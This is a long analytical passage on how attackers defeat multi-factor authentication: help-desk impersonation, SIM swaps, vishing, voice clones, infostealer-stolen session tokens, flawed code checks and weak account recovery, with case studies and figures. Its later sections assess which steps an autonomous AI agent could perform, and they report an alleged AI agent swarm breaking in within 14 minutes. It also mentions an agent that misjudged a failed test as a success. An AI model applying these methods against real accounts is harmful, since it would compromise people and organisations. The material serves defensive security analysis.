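### Complaints, rules and bribed employees

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints that victims of online crime sent to the bureau, mostly from the United States.

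| Year | SIM-swap complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | $17,900 |

Complaints fell by 10% in two years and losses by 64%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 60%. One possible reason is that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges now rely less on text messages. Chance is another possible reason, because a few very large thefts can dominate a total this small. Complaints also undercount swaps, because some victims never report the crime and others may report only the theft that followed.

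The same data include about 4,700 complaints in 2025 about callers who posed as a bank's support staff and took over the customer's account. Losses from this fraud were $359.7 million, roughly 20 times those from SIM swaps. Criminals apparently find it easier or more profitable to deceive the customer than the phone company.

By the time of the Princeton study, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had for over a decade barred phone companies from relying on easily found personal details to verify customers who asked for call records. In November 2023 it adopted rules specifically for SIM swaps and port-outs. These require companies to verify a customer's identity securely before moving a number, to notify the customer, and to offer all customers a free lock on their number. Companies were due to comply from July 8, 2024, but days earlier the FCC postponed the deadline until the White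 House budget office had reviewed the rules. The deadline therefore can't explain much of the large drop in losses between 2023 and 2024, although some companies may have made changes early.

Identity checks don't help if the employee who runs them is working for the attacker. Schneier notes in *SIM Hijacking* that people inside phone companies are sometimes involved. In March 2024, a former phone company manager pleaded guilty in New Jersey to moving customers' numbers for $1,000 in bitcoin per swap. Such an employee can record that the customer passed the check, and the number moves as it would for a real request. A lock on the number protects against bribery only if staff can't remove it on their own.

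### What a help desk can learn from a voice

An employee who has lost a phone can't use it to prove their identity, so the help desk asks for something else, often an employee number, a date of birth or a manager's name. Anyone who knows these facts can pass the check, and because the facts rarely change, one leak can make them useless as proof of identity for years. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) tells help desks to reject requests backed only by an employee number, a Social Security number or a manager's name, because the extortion group ShinyHunters already holds such data from earlier breaches.

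Support staff also have good reason to doubt their own suspicions. Suppose that one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, that the questions catch nine impostors in ten, and that one real employee in 20 also gets an answer wrong. Out of 1,000 callers, about 51 will fail, and about 50 of those will be real employees. Staff who give a struggling caller another chance will nearly always be right to do so, which makes it hard to refuse the occasional impostor. Asking staff to be more suspicious won't change these numbers much. A fixed rule that sends every failed caller to a stronger check works better, because it doesn't depend on staff judging the caller.

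An attacker can also learn from a call that fails. In the Princeton study, one AT&T representative let the caller guess a date several times and said whether the guesses were getting closer. An organisation that treats each call separately may not notice that several people have asked about the same employee in one week.

### Scattered Spider

Scattered Spider, also known as UNC3944, is a criminal group that targets large companies and the contractors who run their help desks. The FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *Scattered Spider*, an advisory on the group, in 2023, and seven agencies from four countries updated it in July 2025. The group began with broad phishing by email and text message, and later moved to calls aimed at particular people.

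According to the advisory, members first collect personal details about an employee from social media, commercial databases and leaks. They then make several calls, some only to find out what the help desk requires for a reset. In the last call, a member poses as the employee and persuades the help desk to reset the password, move the second factor to a device the group controls, or both. The account is usually a single sign-on account, which gives access to many of the company's applications. Once inside, the group registers more of its own devices.

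The same group has used push fatigue and SIM swaps, and has posed as IT staff to get one-time codes from employees. It evidently uses whichever method a company has not blocked. Its members often join the victim's conference calls about the intrusion to hear how the defenders plan to remove them.

In complaints against two alleged members, the Justice Department attributes more than 100 intrusions and more than $100 million in ransom payments to the group. The Record reports that nearly all the attacks in one complaint began with a call to a help desk asking for a password reset. These are allegations, but they match what the agencies describe.

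### The Co-op's reset in April 2025

*UK economic security* (2025), a transcript of evidence to Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee, describes a help-desk reset at the Co-op, a member-owned British retailer. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital officer, said that the attackers impersonated a colleague, correctly answered "a number of security questions", and got the colleague's account reset on April 25, 2025. They began to misuse the account about an hour later.

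The Co-op's systems detected the misuse within minutes and restricted the account. Staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking the intruders out of other accounts, and by Sunday they had restricted remote access. The following Thursday they found software on the network trying to contact the attackers, so they cut off that part of the network and rebuilt about 40 important machines. Service returned after around two weeks. The attackers had copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth, but had not managed to deploy ransomware.

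Elsey did not mention a second factor when he described the entry, so this case is better evidence about identity checks than about MFA. The caller answered the questions correctly, so the check worked as designed. The first misuse came an hour after the reset. If the Co-op had notified the real colleague and held the reset for a day, the colleague would have had time to object.

Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, had suffered an intrusion eight days earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the company had two-factor login and that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation", which partly involved a third party. M&S discovered the intruders after two days and estimated that the attack would cut its profit by £300 million before insurance. Faster detection may have spared the Co-op some of that damage, but M&S also had older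 and more closely connected systems and sold a third of its clothing and homeware online.

### Calls to employees in 2026

Attackers can also register their own device without involving a help desk. In January 2026 two groups phoned employees and claimed to be from the company's IT department. The Hacker News (2026) summarises *Vishing for Access*, Mandiant's report on the campaign, which names the groups UNC6661 and UNC6671. ("Vishing" is short for voice phishing.)

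UNC6661's callers told employees to update their MFA settings and sent them to a fake login page with their company's branding. The group used the page to collect their single sign-on passwords and one-time codes, as in relay phishing. It then registered its own device as a second factor on their accounts and copied data from the company's cloud applications. Extortion under the ShinyHunters name followed. UNC6671 used the same approach to get into the accounts of some customers of the login provider Okta, and downloaded files from Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive.

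An attacker who has registered a device, as in the Cisco intrusion of 2022, can answer later MFA requests without the employee, and changing the password doesn't remove the device. Mandiant therefore tells companies under attack to disable the compromised accounts, revoke every active session and temporarily stop all new device registrations.

If a service requires only a password and a code to add a device, an attacker who has just relayed both can add one. Requiring an existing passkey as well would stop the attack at that point, but employees who lost their only passkey would have to go to the help desk.

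Voice phishing was the most common way attackers gained access in the cloud cases in *M-Trends 2026*, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says attackers continued to move from traditional phishing to phone calls in the second half of 2025.

### Cloned voices and automated callers

AI can be used in such calls in two ways. A person can run the conversation and use software to sound like somebody else, or a system can hold the whole conversation by turning speech into text, composing a reply and speaking it. An autonomous agent could make the call only in the second way.

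Cloned voices are convincing. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. When judging a single voice, they recognised clones as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. However, the listeners heard recordings and could not ask questions.

Voice cloning is less useful against a help desk than against somebody who knows the voice, such as an employee who gets a call that appears to come from their manager. Help-desk staff at a large company have usually never heard the impersonated employee speak, so any plausible voice will do, and Scattered Spider's members have succeeded without matching one.

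There is less evidence about fully automated calls. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system from publicly available AI models and had it phone 240 participants. About half gave it sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had warned about such calls. The participants were playing a role and had nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than real employees. However, the models of late 2026 are much better at conversation than those of 2024. The experiment shows that software can conduct a persuasive call from start to finish, but it didn't test whether software can persuade trained help-desk staff to perform a reset.

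Confirmed criminal use of voice cloning mostly involves other kinds of fraud. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to scams that imitate a relative in distress, which the FBI associates with voice cloning. In May 2025 the FBI also warned that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials to get into people's personal accounts. A recorded message is much easier to produce than a live conversation, which requires responding to the other person.

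Only 14 of the 971 SIM-swap complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. That count is almost no evidence of how often callers used it, because the caller speaks to the phone company and the victim never hears the call. A phone company or help desk would have to examine its own recordings to find out.

### Checks that can stop a reset

Most defences replace a question about facts with contact that an impostor would find harder to fake. Mandiant and Lee and colleagues recommend several.

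| Check | What it shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back to the number on file | The caller can answer that number | The attacker has already taken the number with a SIM swap |
| Live video with an identity card beside the face | The face matches the card | The card is forged, or software alters the face |
| Approval from the employee's known manager | A manager vouches for the request | The manager approves without speaking to the employee |
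| Visit in person | Somebody matching the card is present | The card is forged, or the employee works far away |
| Delay, with a notice to the owner | The owner has had time to object | The owner doesn't see the notice |
| Lock on the phone number | Somebody removed the lock first | Staff can remove it for a caller |

A call-back works because an impostor who fakes caller ID still can't normally receive calls to the real number. A SIM swap removes that protection, and Scattered Spider has carried out SIM swaps before calling help desks. A company that relies on call-backs therefore also depends on its employees' phone companies. Calling a desk phone or an internal video account avoids that dependence.

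Live video is harder to fake than a voice, though that may change. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lip movements didn't fully match the sound. Help-desk staff are more likely to notice a fake if they have a photograph of the employee and ask an unexpected question. Mandiant suggests video as a temporary measure when risk is heightened, and a visit in person when video isn't possible.

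Delays keep real employees from working. Lee and colleagues suggest a 24-hour wait for SIM swaps only after a caller has failed a check, so most customers would not have to wait. An employer could do the same, or delay only requests from administrators, since an attacker could do the most damage with their accounts. The notice should go to several places, since an attacker who has taken over a phone number will also receive its text messages.

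In 2019, T-Mobile's number lock stopped port-outs but not SIM swaps, and the company did not offer it to prepaid customers. That September, the Princeton team asked all five companies for extra protection on prepaid accounts, and none offered any beyond what the accounts already used. The FCC's 2023 rules cover both SIM swaps and port-outs, for prepaid and postpaid customers.

I know of no published trial that measures how many fraudulent resets any of these checks stop. The closest evidence is the 20 calls to Tracfone and US Mobile, where every swap depended on staff skipping the check. This suggests that an employer should first set its software to refuse a reset until somebody has completed the check, because a stronger check adds little if staff can skip it.

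Passkeys would defeat the false login page that UNC6661 used, but not a reset in which staff replace the passkey after a phone call.

### Which steps an agent could take by phone or chat

An agent could do most of the preparation alone. It can collect an employee's details from public pages and leaked data, and call or write to a help desk at any hour. If the help desk accepts requests by chat, the agent doesn't need a voice. It could also contact many companies at once. After a reset, it could log in and register another device within seconds, whereas the Co-op's attackers took an hour.

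The reset still requires somebody with authority to make a mistake. An automated help desk that resets accounts after a few questions would remove that requirement, because the agent would only have to give the right answers. An agent calling employees directly, as UNC6661 did, would need one of them to enter a password and a code on a fake page.

To carry out a SIM swap, an agent would have to deceive the phone company's staff or bribe one of them. It could offer and pay the bribe online, but an employee would have to accept. The agent would also need a phone or modem to receive the number, and somebody to set one up if it didn't already have access to one.

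Requiring an in-person visit is the clearest barrier, since an automated agent would have to recruit someone to appear with a forged ID card. Live video is a weaker barrier because software can generate a face. Calling back a number the attacker doesn't control stops automated agents and human callers equally well.

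## Stolen session tokens

An attacker who copies a user's session token doesn't have to log in, because the service accepts the token as proof that the user has already logged in. Unless the service also checks something else, such as the IP address, it can't tell the copy from the original, even if the user logged in with a passkey.

A relay phishing site captures the session token during login. Malware on the user's computer can copy it at any time afterwards, without a fake login page.

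### Access tokens, refresh tokens and cookies

How long a stolen token stays useful depends on its type. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* and *Refresh tokens* give the default lifetimes for Entra ID, its login service for organisations.

| Token | What it does | Default lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Opens one resource, such as a mailbox, for one user in one app | 60 to 90 minutes, or up to 28 hours if the service can cancel it early |
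| Refresh token | Obtains new access tokens without another login | 90 days without use (24 hours for apps that run entirely in a web page) |
| Temporary browser cookie | Keeps a browser logged in until the user closes it | 24 hours without use |
| Persistent browser cookie | Keeps a browser logged in after the user closes it | 90 days without use |

A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token because it lasts longer and can obtain access tokens for every resource that the user and the app have permission to reach.

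A browser cookie expires after 24 hours or 90 days, but each use restarts that period. Microsoft sets no maximum age for these cookies, so one in regular use can last until somebody revokes it. NIST recommends a daily login, which is much stricter. Simons (2017) explained in *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* that Microsoft adopted its long refresh-token defaults to "eliminate unnecessary signin prompts". Since 2021, administrators have not been able to change the refresh and cookie lifetimes directly, but they can set how often users must log in again.

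A short lifetime for one token gives little protection if the thief also has a longer-lived one. Many business applications accept a Microsoft login for an hour and then require a new one. Microsoft often issues the new login without prompting the user, because the browser cookie is still valid. A thief with that cookie can also get a new login without a prompt.

### How infostealers supply the market

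An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from a computer. According to Dutch police, infostealers usually reach computers through software downloaded from untrustworthy sources or through phishing emails. Microsoft also lists malicious adverts and ClickFix, a trick that gets people to run a harmful command.

The malware sends what it finds to its operator in a package called a log. *Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of how victims become infected, examined 53,896 anonymised logs from the summer of 2025. It describes logs that contain details of the computer, the browsing history and a list of files. A buyer can therefore often tell where the victim works and which accounts might be valuable.

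Different criminals usually handle each stage. One group spreads the malware, brokers sell the stolen data or the access it gives, and buyers such as ransomware groups use what they buy to break into companies. According to Microsoft, the security company Intel 471 identified 368 access brokers with more than 4,000 victims in one year. About 80% of the brokers' break-ins began with an attack on credentials.

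Estimates of the supply vary widely:

| Source of the count | Period | Stolen credentials | Infected computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | 2025 | About 890 million (calculated) | About 10 million (calculated) |
| KELA | 2025 | At least 347 million | About 3.9 million |
| Flashpoint | First half of 2026 | 1.7 billion | Not given |
| Police, from one operation | November 2026 | About 6.4 million | More than 40,000 |

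The first three are companies that sell information about such thefts. Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* reports 276 million credentials that came with active session cookies, 31% of all the credentials it traced to malware, and an average of 87 credentials per device. The totals in the table follow from these numbers. KELA's figures, from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Track 2.9 Billion Compromised Credentials* (2026), average 89 credentials per computer. Because these averages are so close, the two companies' totals differ mainly because they saw different numbers of infected computers. *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Flashpoint's count.

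Only Recorded Future's figures count cookies separately, and many of those 276 million would have expired before anyone tried them. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* argues that thieves now prefer tokens and cookies because stolen passwords are losing value. Recorded Future's data don't show this shift in what the malware collects. Credentials with cookies rose by 30% between the first and second halves of 2025, but all credentials from malware rose by 50%, so the share with cookies fell from about 34% to 29%. An infostealer can copy passwords and cookies together, so any shift is more likely to be in what buyers choose to use.

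### The action against Lumma

Lumma was the most common infostealer in Microsoft's data for the year to June 2025. Its developer rented it out for $250 to $1,000, offered a $20,000 option that included the source code, and claimed about 400 active clients in late 2023. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports more than 394,000 infected Windows computers between March 16 and May 16, 2025. India and Russia had the most infections, and only about 4% were in the United States. The FBI identified at least 1.7 million data thefts using Lumma, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation*.

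In May 2025 Microsoft used a US court order to seize or block about 2,300 of Lumma's domains. The Justice Department seized the pages where customers logged in to the service, and authorities in Europe and Japan helped suspend local infrastructure. SC Media reports that Lumma's operators announced three new domains to customers on May 20, but the authorities seized those too.

The operation cut infected computers off from the people who controlled the malware, but only the services that issued the tokens could cancel those that criminals had already copied.

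Lumma survived on a smaller scale. Recorded Future says Lumma's operators moved to hosting companies that tolerate crime and continued with a select group of customers. Other infostealers, including Rhadamanthys, Vidar and StealC, took over much of the business. Police dismantled Rhadamanthys in November 2025, in an operation against malware infrastructure that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025). Vidar then became the leading infostealer.

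Police and Microsoft took down StealC's servers in June 2026, but its operators rebuilt the network, and police dismantled more than 100 servers in November. Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that the second operation led to no arrests. ReversingLabs' *Infostealers highlight malware-as-a-service trend* describes Remus, a newer infostealer, as a potential variant of Lumma.

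Recorded Future identified 90% more stolen credentials in the last three months of 2025 than in the first three, so the action against Lumma evidently did not shrink the overall supply for long. It may still have slowed the growth, and some of the increase could come from better monitoring by Recorded Future.

### A stolen session at CircleCI

CircleCI runs a service that builds and tests other companies' software, so it stores many of their keys and passwords. CircleCI (2023) reports that an intruder used malware on an engineer's laptop to steal a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened with a second factor.

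| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 16, 2022 | Malware infects the laptop, and antivirus software misses it |
| December 19 | The intruder starts to explore CircleCI's systems |
| December 22 | The intruder copies customer data |
| December 29 | A customer reports suspicious activity in its GitHub account |
| January 4, 2023 | CircleCI shuts off the engineer's access |

The stolen cookie let the intruder impersonate the engineer from another location. The engineer had privileges to create access tokens for CircleCI's live systems, and the intruder used them to reach customers' stored keys and tokens. CircleCI had encrypted this data, but the intruder also took encryption keys from a running program. By the time CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to their other systems. CircleCI could not check whether other customers had been affected, because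 the stolen keys opened systems it did not own.

MFA worked as designed when the engineer logged in, but the intruder never had to complete an MFA check. A customer gave the first warning a week after the data was stolen.

A shorter session might have stopped the intrusion. If the malware copied the cookie on December 16 and CircleCI ended every session after 24 hours, that cookie would have expired before December 19. But CircleCI does not say how long its sessions lasted or when the cookie was stolen, and the malware could have copied a new cookie after the engineer's next login.

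CircleCI responded by limiting access to live systems to fewer employees and requiring additional authentication from those who kept it, so that a stolen session alone would not be enough to get in. It also planned to make permissions expire sooner.

### Why the delay before use matters

An attacker can use a stolen token only until it expires or the service revokes it. Suppose an employee logs in at 9:00 on Monday and receives an access token that lasts 75 minutes, a cookie that expires after 24 hours regardless of use, and a refresh token that expires after 90 days without use. Malware copies all three at 10:00.

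| Attacker's first attempt | Access token | 24-hour cookie | Refresh token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:01 | Works for another 14 minutes | Works for almost 23 hours | Works |
| Monday, 14:00 | Expired | Works for another 19 hours | Works |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Expired | Expired | Works |
| A month later | Expired | Expired | Works |

In practice, malware can strike at any point in a token's life. If every moment is equally likely, a token has a fixed lifetime L and the attacker uses it after a delay d that is shorter than L, then

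chance that the token still works = 1 − d / L

If an attacker steals a 24-hour session cookie at a random point in its lifetime, the cookie has a 50% chance of still working 12 hours later and a 99.9% chance one minute later. Shortening the session to eight hours would stop an attacker who waits 12 hours. An attacker who waits one minute would still succeed 99.8% of the time, but would have access for about four hours on average instead of 12.

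Speed matters more as the number of logs grows. Suppose a buyer has 1,000 new logs, each with one 24-hour cookie. A person who spends five minutes on each log, without a break, would find about 140 cookies that still work. Software that tests all of them within a minute would find almost 1,000.

Recorded Future indexed 36% of stolen credentials within 24 hours of the theft, 53% within a week and 85% within a month. If buyers were equally slow, a 24-hour session limit would make most stolen cookies expire before anyone bought them. But buyers may get them sooner, because Recorded Future watches criminal markets from outside and says that sellers often list logs within hours.

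Criminals can also cut the delay by arranging the handover in advance. Mandiant found that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to a second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the initial infection. The wait for a buyer can therefore almost disappear, although Mandiant's figures cover all kinds of access, not token sales specifically.

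When a session has no maximum age, an attacker who uses a stolen cookie before it expires can also prolong the session. Each use of Microsoft's cookies resets their expiry period, so a program can keep the session open until somebody revokes it or the organisation's own rules require a new login.

### Revocation and tokens tied to a device

Shorter sessions limit what a thief can do, but users have to log in more often and apps have to request new tokens more often, which Microsoft warns can slow the apps down. Revoking a token before it expires avoids these problems. Microsoft's longer-lived access tokens stop working almost immediately when an administrator disables the account or the user changes the password. But someone must first discover the theft, which CircleCI did almost three weeks after the infection. Recorded Future advises companies to reset an employee's password and end all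 of the employee's sessions when their credentials appear in an infostealer log. The retailer 7-Eleven has automated both steps and used them on more than 330 alerts.

A service can also tie a token to a device by requiring the browser to prove that it has access to a private key stored in the device's hardware. A token copied to another computer then fails, which would remove much of the resale value of infostealer logs. However, malware still running on the original device can send requests through the user's browser or get the same proof from the hardware. *User Profiles* (2025) found a similar weakness in the encryption that browsers use for saved logins, since software with access to a browser's files could reuse the logins anyway. Tying tokens to devices therefore forces the attacker to work through the infected computer, where security software may detect the activity. Detection is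 less likely on personal devices, which Recorded Future says account for most infections that expose work accounts.

### What an autonomous agent would need

An agent would need to get a token from a market, an infected computer or the organisation's own systems, if it already had access to them. Buying a token requires a seller who accepts the agent's payment, but the agent doesn't have to deceive the seller, who profits from the sale. Taking one from an infected computer usually depends on a user's mistake, such as running a fake download, though someone else may have caused that mistake weeks earlier. An agent that had entered the organisation's systems through a software flaw might find tokens on the machines it reached, without a user making any new mistake.

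An AI agent could read the logs to find valuable accounts, then test the tokens, open the accounts and search them before the sessions expire. *Tracking What Works* used a language model in a similar way, to work out from each log how the victim had become infected.

There is less evidence that criminals already run this whole sequence automatically. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* reports Flashpoint's view that criminals moved in 2025 towards systems that need minimal human input. Its figures count online discussions of AI, not intrusions. They are also hard to reconcile, with more than 1.5 billion discussions over the year but only about 6 million in the busiest month.

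The agent can't use a token that has expired, been revoked or been tied to a device it doesn't control. A service can also require the second factor again before a sensitive action, such as creating new access keys. If none of these measures applies, the agent can act as the user without anyone approving a prompt, reading out a code or answering the phone.

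## Errors in how services check the second factor

A mistake in the software that checks the second factor can let in somebody who doesn't have it, even if the service requires it at every login. The intruder usually still needs the password, unlike someone who has stolen a session token.

| Error | What the service should do | What it does instead | Would accepting only passkeys help? |
|---|---|---|---|
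| Code not tied to the account | Send the code to the address on file, and accept it only for that account | Sends the code wherever the login request says, or accepts another user's code | Yes, there is no code to send |
| No effective limit on guesses | Count wrong codes against the account | Counts them separately for each session, or not at all | Yes, nobody can feasibly guess a signature |
| A step that can be skipped | Refuse every request until both checks have passed | Accepts some requests after the password alone | No |
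| Recovery that removes the factor | Ask for proof about as strong as the lost factor | Turns MFA off for anyone who can read the user's email | No |

### A code sent to the wrong inbox

Reflectiz, a website security company, had an AI agent test the live website of a major insurer in an authorized assessment. The site normally texted a login code to the phone number on the customer's account, but the request for the code included fields for the delivery channel and address. The agent changed the channel to email and entered the address of an inbox it controlled. The server sent a valid code there without checking that the address belonged to the account, and the agent used it to log in.

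The agent had started by reading the site's JavaScript, which any visitor's browser receives, and the requests its pages sent. The two fields suggested a flaw, but the server could still have ignored the changed values or rejected the login later, so the agent tested the idea on the live site. Its guardrails stopped the test once the login had succeeded, and Reflectiz reported the flaw to the insurer.

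This account comes from The Hacker News' *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (2026), a sponsored article by the vendor that promotes the agent. The flaw it describes is plausible and simple, but one success doesn't show how often the agent finds such flaws. An attacker would also have needed the customer's identifiers. If those weren't secret, the code was the only real proof of identity in that login.

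The fix is simple too. The server should look up the address itself and ignore any address in the request. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, already tells testers to check whether codes are tied to the correct account.

### How many guesses it takes

An attacker with the right password can also try to guess the code. There are a million possible six-digit codes. If the service accepts w of them at any moment and the attacker makes k random guesses, then

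chance of success = 1 − (1 − w / 1,000,000)ᵏ

Setting the chance to one half gives k ≈ 693,000 / w. If a service accepts an app's previous, current and next codes to allow for slow or fast clocks, three codes are valid at once.

| Codes valid at once | Chance with 10 guesses | Chance with 100 guesses | Guesses for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 693,000 |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 231,000 |
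| 6 | 0.006% | 0.06% | 116,000 |

Accepting a few extra codes does little harm if the service stops the attacker after ten or a hundred guesses, but without a limit, software can make hundreds of thousands of guesses.

In 2024, Microsoft allowed up to ten wrong codes per login session but didn't limit wrong codes across the whole account. Anyone with the password could keep opening new sessions and guess in many of them at the same time, which is how researchers at the security company Oasis got around the limit (Hason, 2025, *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass*). Microsoft also accepted each app code for about three minutes, six times the usual 30 seconds.

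At the rate the researchers reached, they had a 3% chance of guessing a particular code before it expired. That corresponds to about 30,000 guesses in three minutes, spread over at least 3,000 sessions. Repeating the attempt 24 times, which takes about 70 minutes, gives

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

Hason acknowledges that the calculation leaves out the other codes that were valid at the same time. If every code lasted three minutes and a new one appeared every 30 seconds, six were valid at any moment. At 10,000 guesses a minute, an attacker would then have an even chance of success after about 12 minutes. The researchers got in several times, and Microsoft never alerted the account's owner to the failed attempts.

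Microsoft acknowledged the problem on June 24, 2024, released a temporary fix on July 4, and released a permanent one on October 9. Oasis disclosed the problem publicly on December 11, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Crack Microsoft Azure MFA in an Hour*. A Microsoft spokesperson said in SC Media's *Critical AuthQuake bug lets attackers bypass Microsoft MFA* that the company had seen no evidence that anyone had used the method against its customers. However, Microsoft added monitoring for this type of abuse only after the report, so earlier attempts may have been harder to detect.

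The permanent fix applies a much stricter limit after a confidential number of failures and keeps it in place for about half a day. For example, if a service had three valid codes and allowed ten guesses every half-day, an attacker would get 20 guesses a day. The attacker would need about 11,550 days, or 32 years, to have an even chance of getting into one account.

Limiting the number of guesses per account protects a large group of accounts less well than a single account. An attacker with the passwords to 23,100 accounts could guess ten codes for each and have an even chance of opening at least one. Hason recommends emailing the owner after a failed second-factor code rather than after a wrong password, because password alerts would produce a lot of noise.

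### A login that ends too early

After checking the password, a service has to record that the login is only half complete, for example by creating a temporary session marked as waiting for the second factor. Every page and app interface that requires a completed login must then reject sessions with that mark. If one of them checks only that a session exists, someone with the password can go straight to it without entering a code.

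This mistake is easy to make in a large application, where different teams may add pages years after others wrote the login. Testing the login page won't reveal it, because that page works correctly. The old mail protocols and the direct Exchange connection described earlier had a similar effect, but in those cases the organisation had left open a route that never supported its second factor.

A passkey doesn't protect an account if the server doesn't require its signature. A safer design denies access by default and issues a usable session only after the user passes both checks, so a page that developers forgot to protect stays closed to anyone who hasn't passed them.

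### Two attacks that involved AI

In May 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group described an exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit used a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, to get past two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool (The Hacker News, *Zero-Day 2FA Bypass for Mass Exploitation*, 2026). The attacker first needed a valid username and password (VPNCentral, *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Build a Zero-Day 2FA Bypass Exploit*).

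The insurer's flaw affected one company's website, but a flaw in a widely used tool can affect every organisation that installs it, so the criminals would have needed to find it only once. They planned to use it on a large scale, but Google worked with the tool's maker to fix it first (see also Jungco, 2026, *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Build Zero-Day Exploit*). Because people planned the operation, it is evidence that AI can help produce a working bypass, but not that an agent can run the attack by itself.

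In November 2026, David Kennedy, who used to hack for the US National Security Agency, told the CNN presenter Erin Burnett about a break-in, still under way, that he was helping one of his customers to deal with. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) reported the interview on November 20. According to Kennedy, more than 30 types of AI agents probed the company's systems at the same time, using valid credentials and exploiting a flaw in how an application handled two-factor authentication. He said they copied a substantial amount of data and encrypted the entire file system with ransomware, all in 14 minutes.

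The company noticed only after about four and a half hours, when its systems produced errors and restarted. If Kennedy's timing is right, even a security team that reacted within half an hour would have been too late.

Nobody has independently verified the account. The public does not know the company's name, the flaw, the full extent of the data theft, who ran the agents or which AI tools they used. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, lists these gaps, but its only source is the IBTimes UK article, so it does not corroborate the account. Kennedy was working on the response and should have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but without the logs it is impossible to judge how much the agents did without human direction, or whether someone had studied the application beforehand.

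### Recovery that removes the second factor

A website that checks the second factor correctly can still switch it off for someone who says they have lost it. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) examined the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer MFA. About 38% told users to contact support and 35% offered backup codes, which users save in advance. A quarter documented no way to recover an account.

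The researchers then tested account recovery on 71 sites. In August and September 2022 they opened an account on each, turned on MFA, and returned after a week with the password and the linked email account but without the second factor or any backup they had set up for it. They regained 37 accounts and lost 30. The other four sites had not answered when the study was submitted.

For 26 of the 37 regained accounts, access to the linked email was enough. On six of these sites, email was the second factor, so the researchers had never lost it. Excluding those six, email access was enough to get past a different second factor on 20 of 65 sites (31%). Many sites also reset forgotten passwords by email, so an intruder who controls the mailbox may not need the password either.

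At other sites, the researchers regained ten accounts by supplying facts such as the date they had opened the account or the name of their internet provider, and some of these facts were available in the mailbox. Four sites restored access immediately without asking for any information. Two business services required the account's owner to approve the request, but the researchers were the only user, so the approval request went to the same mailbox and they approved it themselves.

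Three sites removed the second factor after waiting 3 to 14 days, during which they emailed repeated warnings. An intruder who controls the mailbox could delete those warnings.

Saving backup codes did not always disable the other ways to recover an account. The researchers had saved codes on 39 sites, and got back into 22 of those accounts without using them. Apple was stricter in January 2023, when Büttner and Gruschka modelled its login system. A user who chose a printable recovery key had no other way to recover the account. Such a rule stops an impostor from getting around the key by persuading support staff or using an online recovery form, but a user who loses the key may lose the account.

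The 52% recovery rate can't be generalized to the whole web. Amft and colleagues picked 28 of the sites for their popularity, 27 at random and 16 by hand, some of them for unusual recovery rules. They left out sites that required a contract, a credit card or an identity document to open an account, which excludes most banks. The researchers' test accounts were also almost unused. Some support teams gave this as a reason to restore access, while others thought it meant the researchers could just open a new account. Another 13 sites asked for identifying documents, which the researchers declined to send, so they didn't test how well those checks work.

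In a separate study cited by Amft and colleagues, Gerlitz and colleagues also recovered about half of their accounts. Sites may have tightened their rules since 2022, but users have no easy way to find out. Only nine of the 71 help pages matched the MFA and recovery options that the researchers found.

### How often AI agents find such flaws

Published tests of AI agents cover login flaws among other website flaws, with mixed results. The agent system in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) solved 83% of 29 challenges on access control, which decides what each user may see or do. It solved 33% of the challenges on authentication flaws, including ways to bypass a login.

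Agents have particular trouble with flaws in an application's logic, where each request looks normal but the result breaks a rule. The insurer's login had this kind of flaw in its request for a code. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) tested two agents on hacking exercises and found that both consistently missed flaws in an application's workflow. The agents searched mainly for common technical bugs instead of working out how the application was supposed to behave.

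*Discovery or Memorization?* (October 2026) reports a larger test that focused on logic flaws. Agents succeeded in 14.6% of 1,584 attempts and failed in the other 1,353. The most common reason for failure was that the agent didn't infer the business or authorization rule that the flaw broke. In another 14% of failures, the agent misjudged its own result. One model, MiniMax M2.5, counted an attempt as a success because the server returned a success status code, although the page showed that access was unauthorized.

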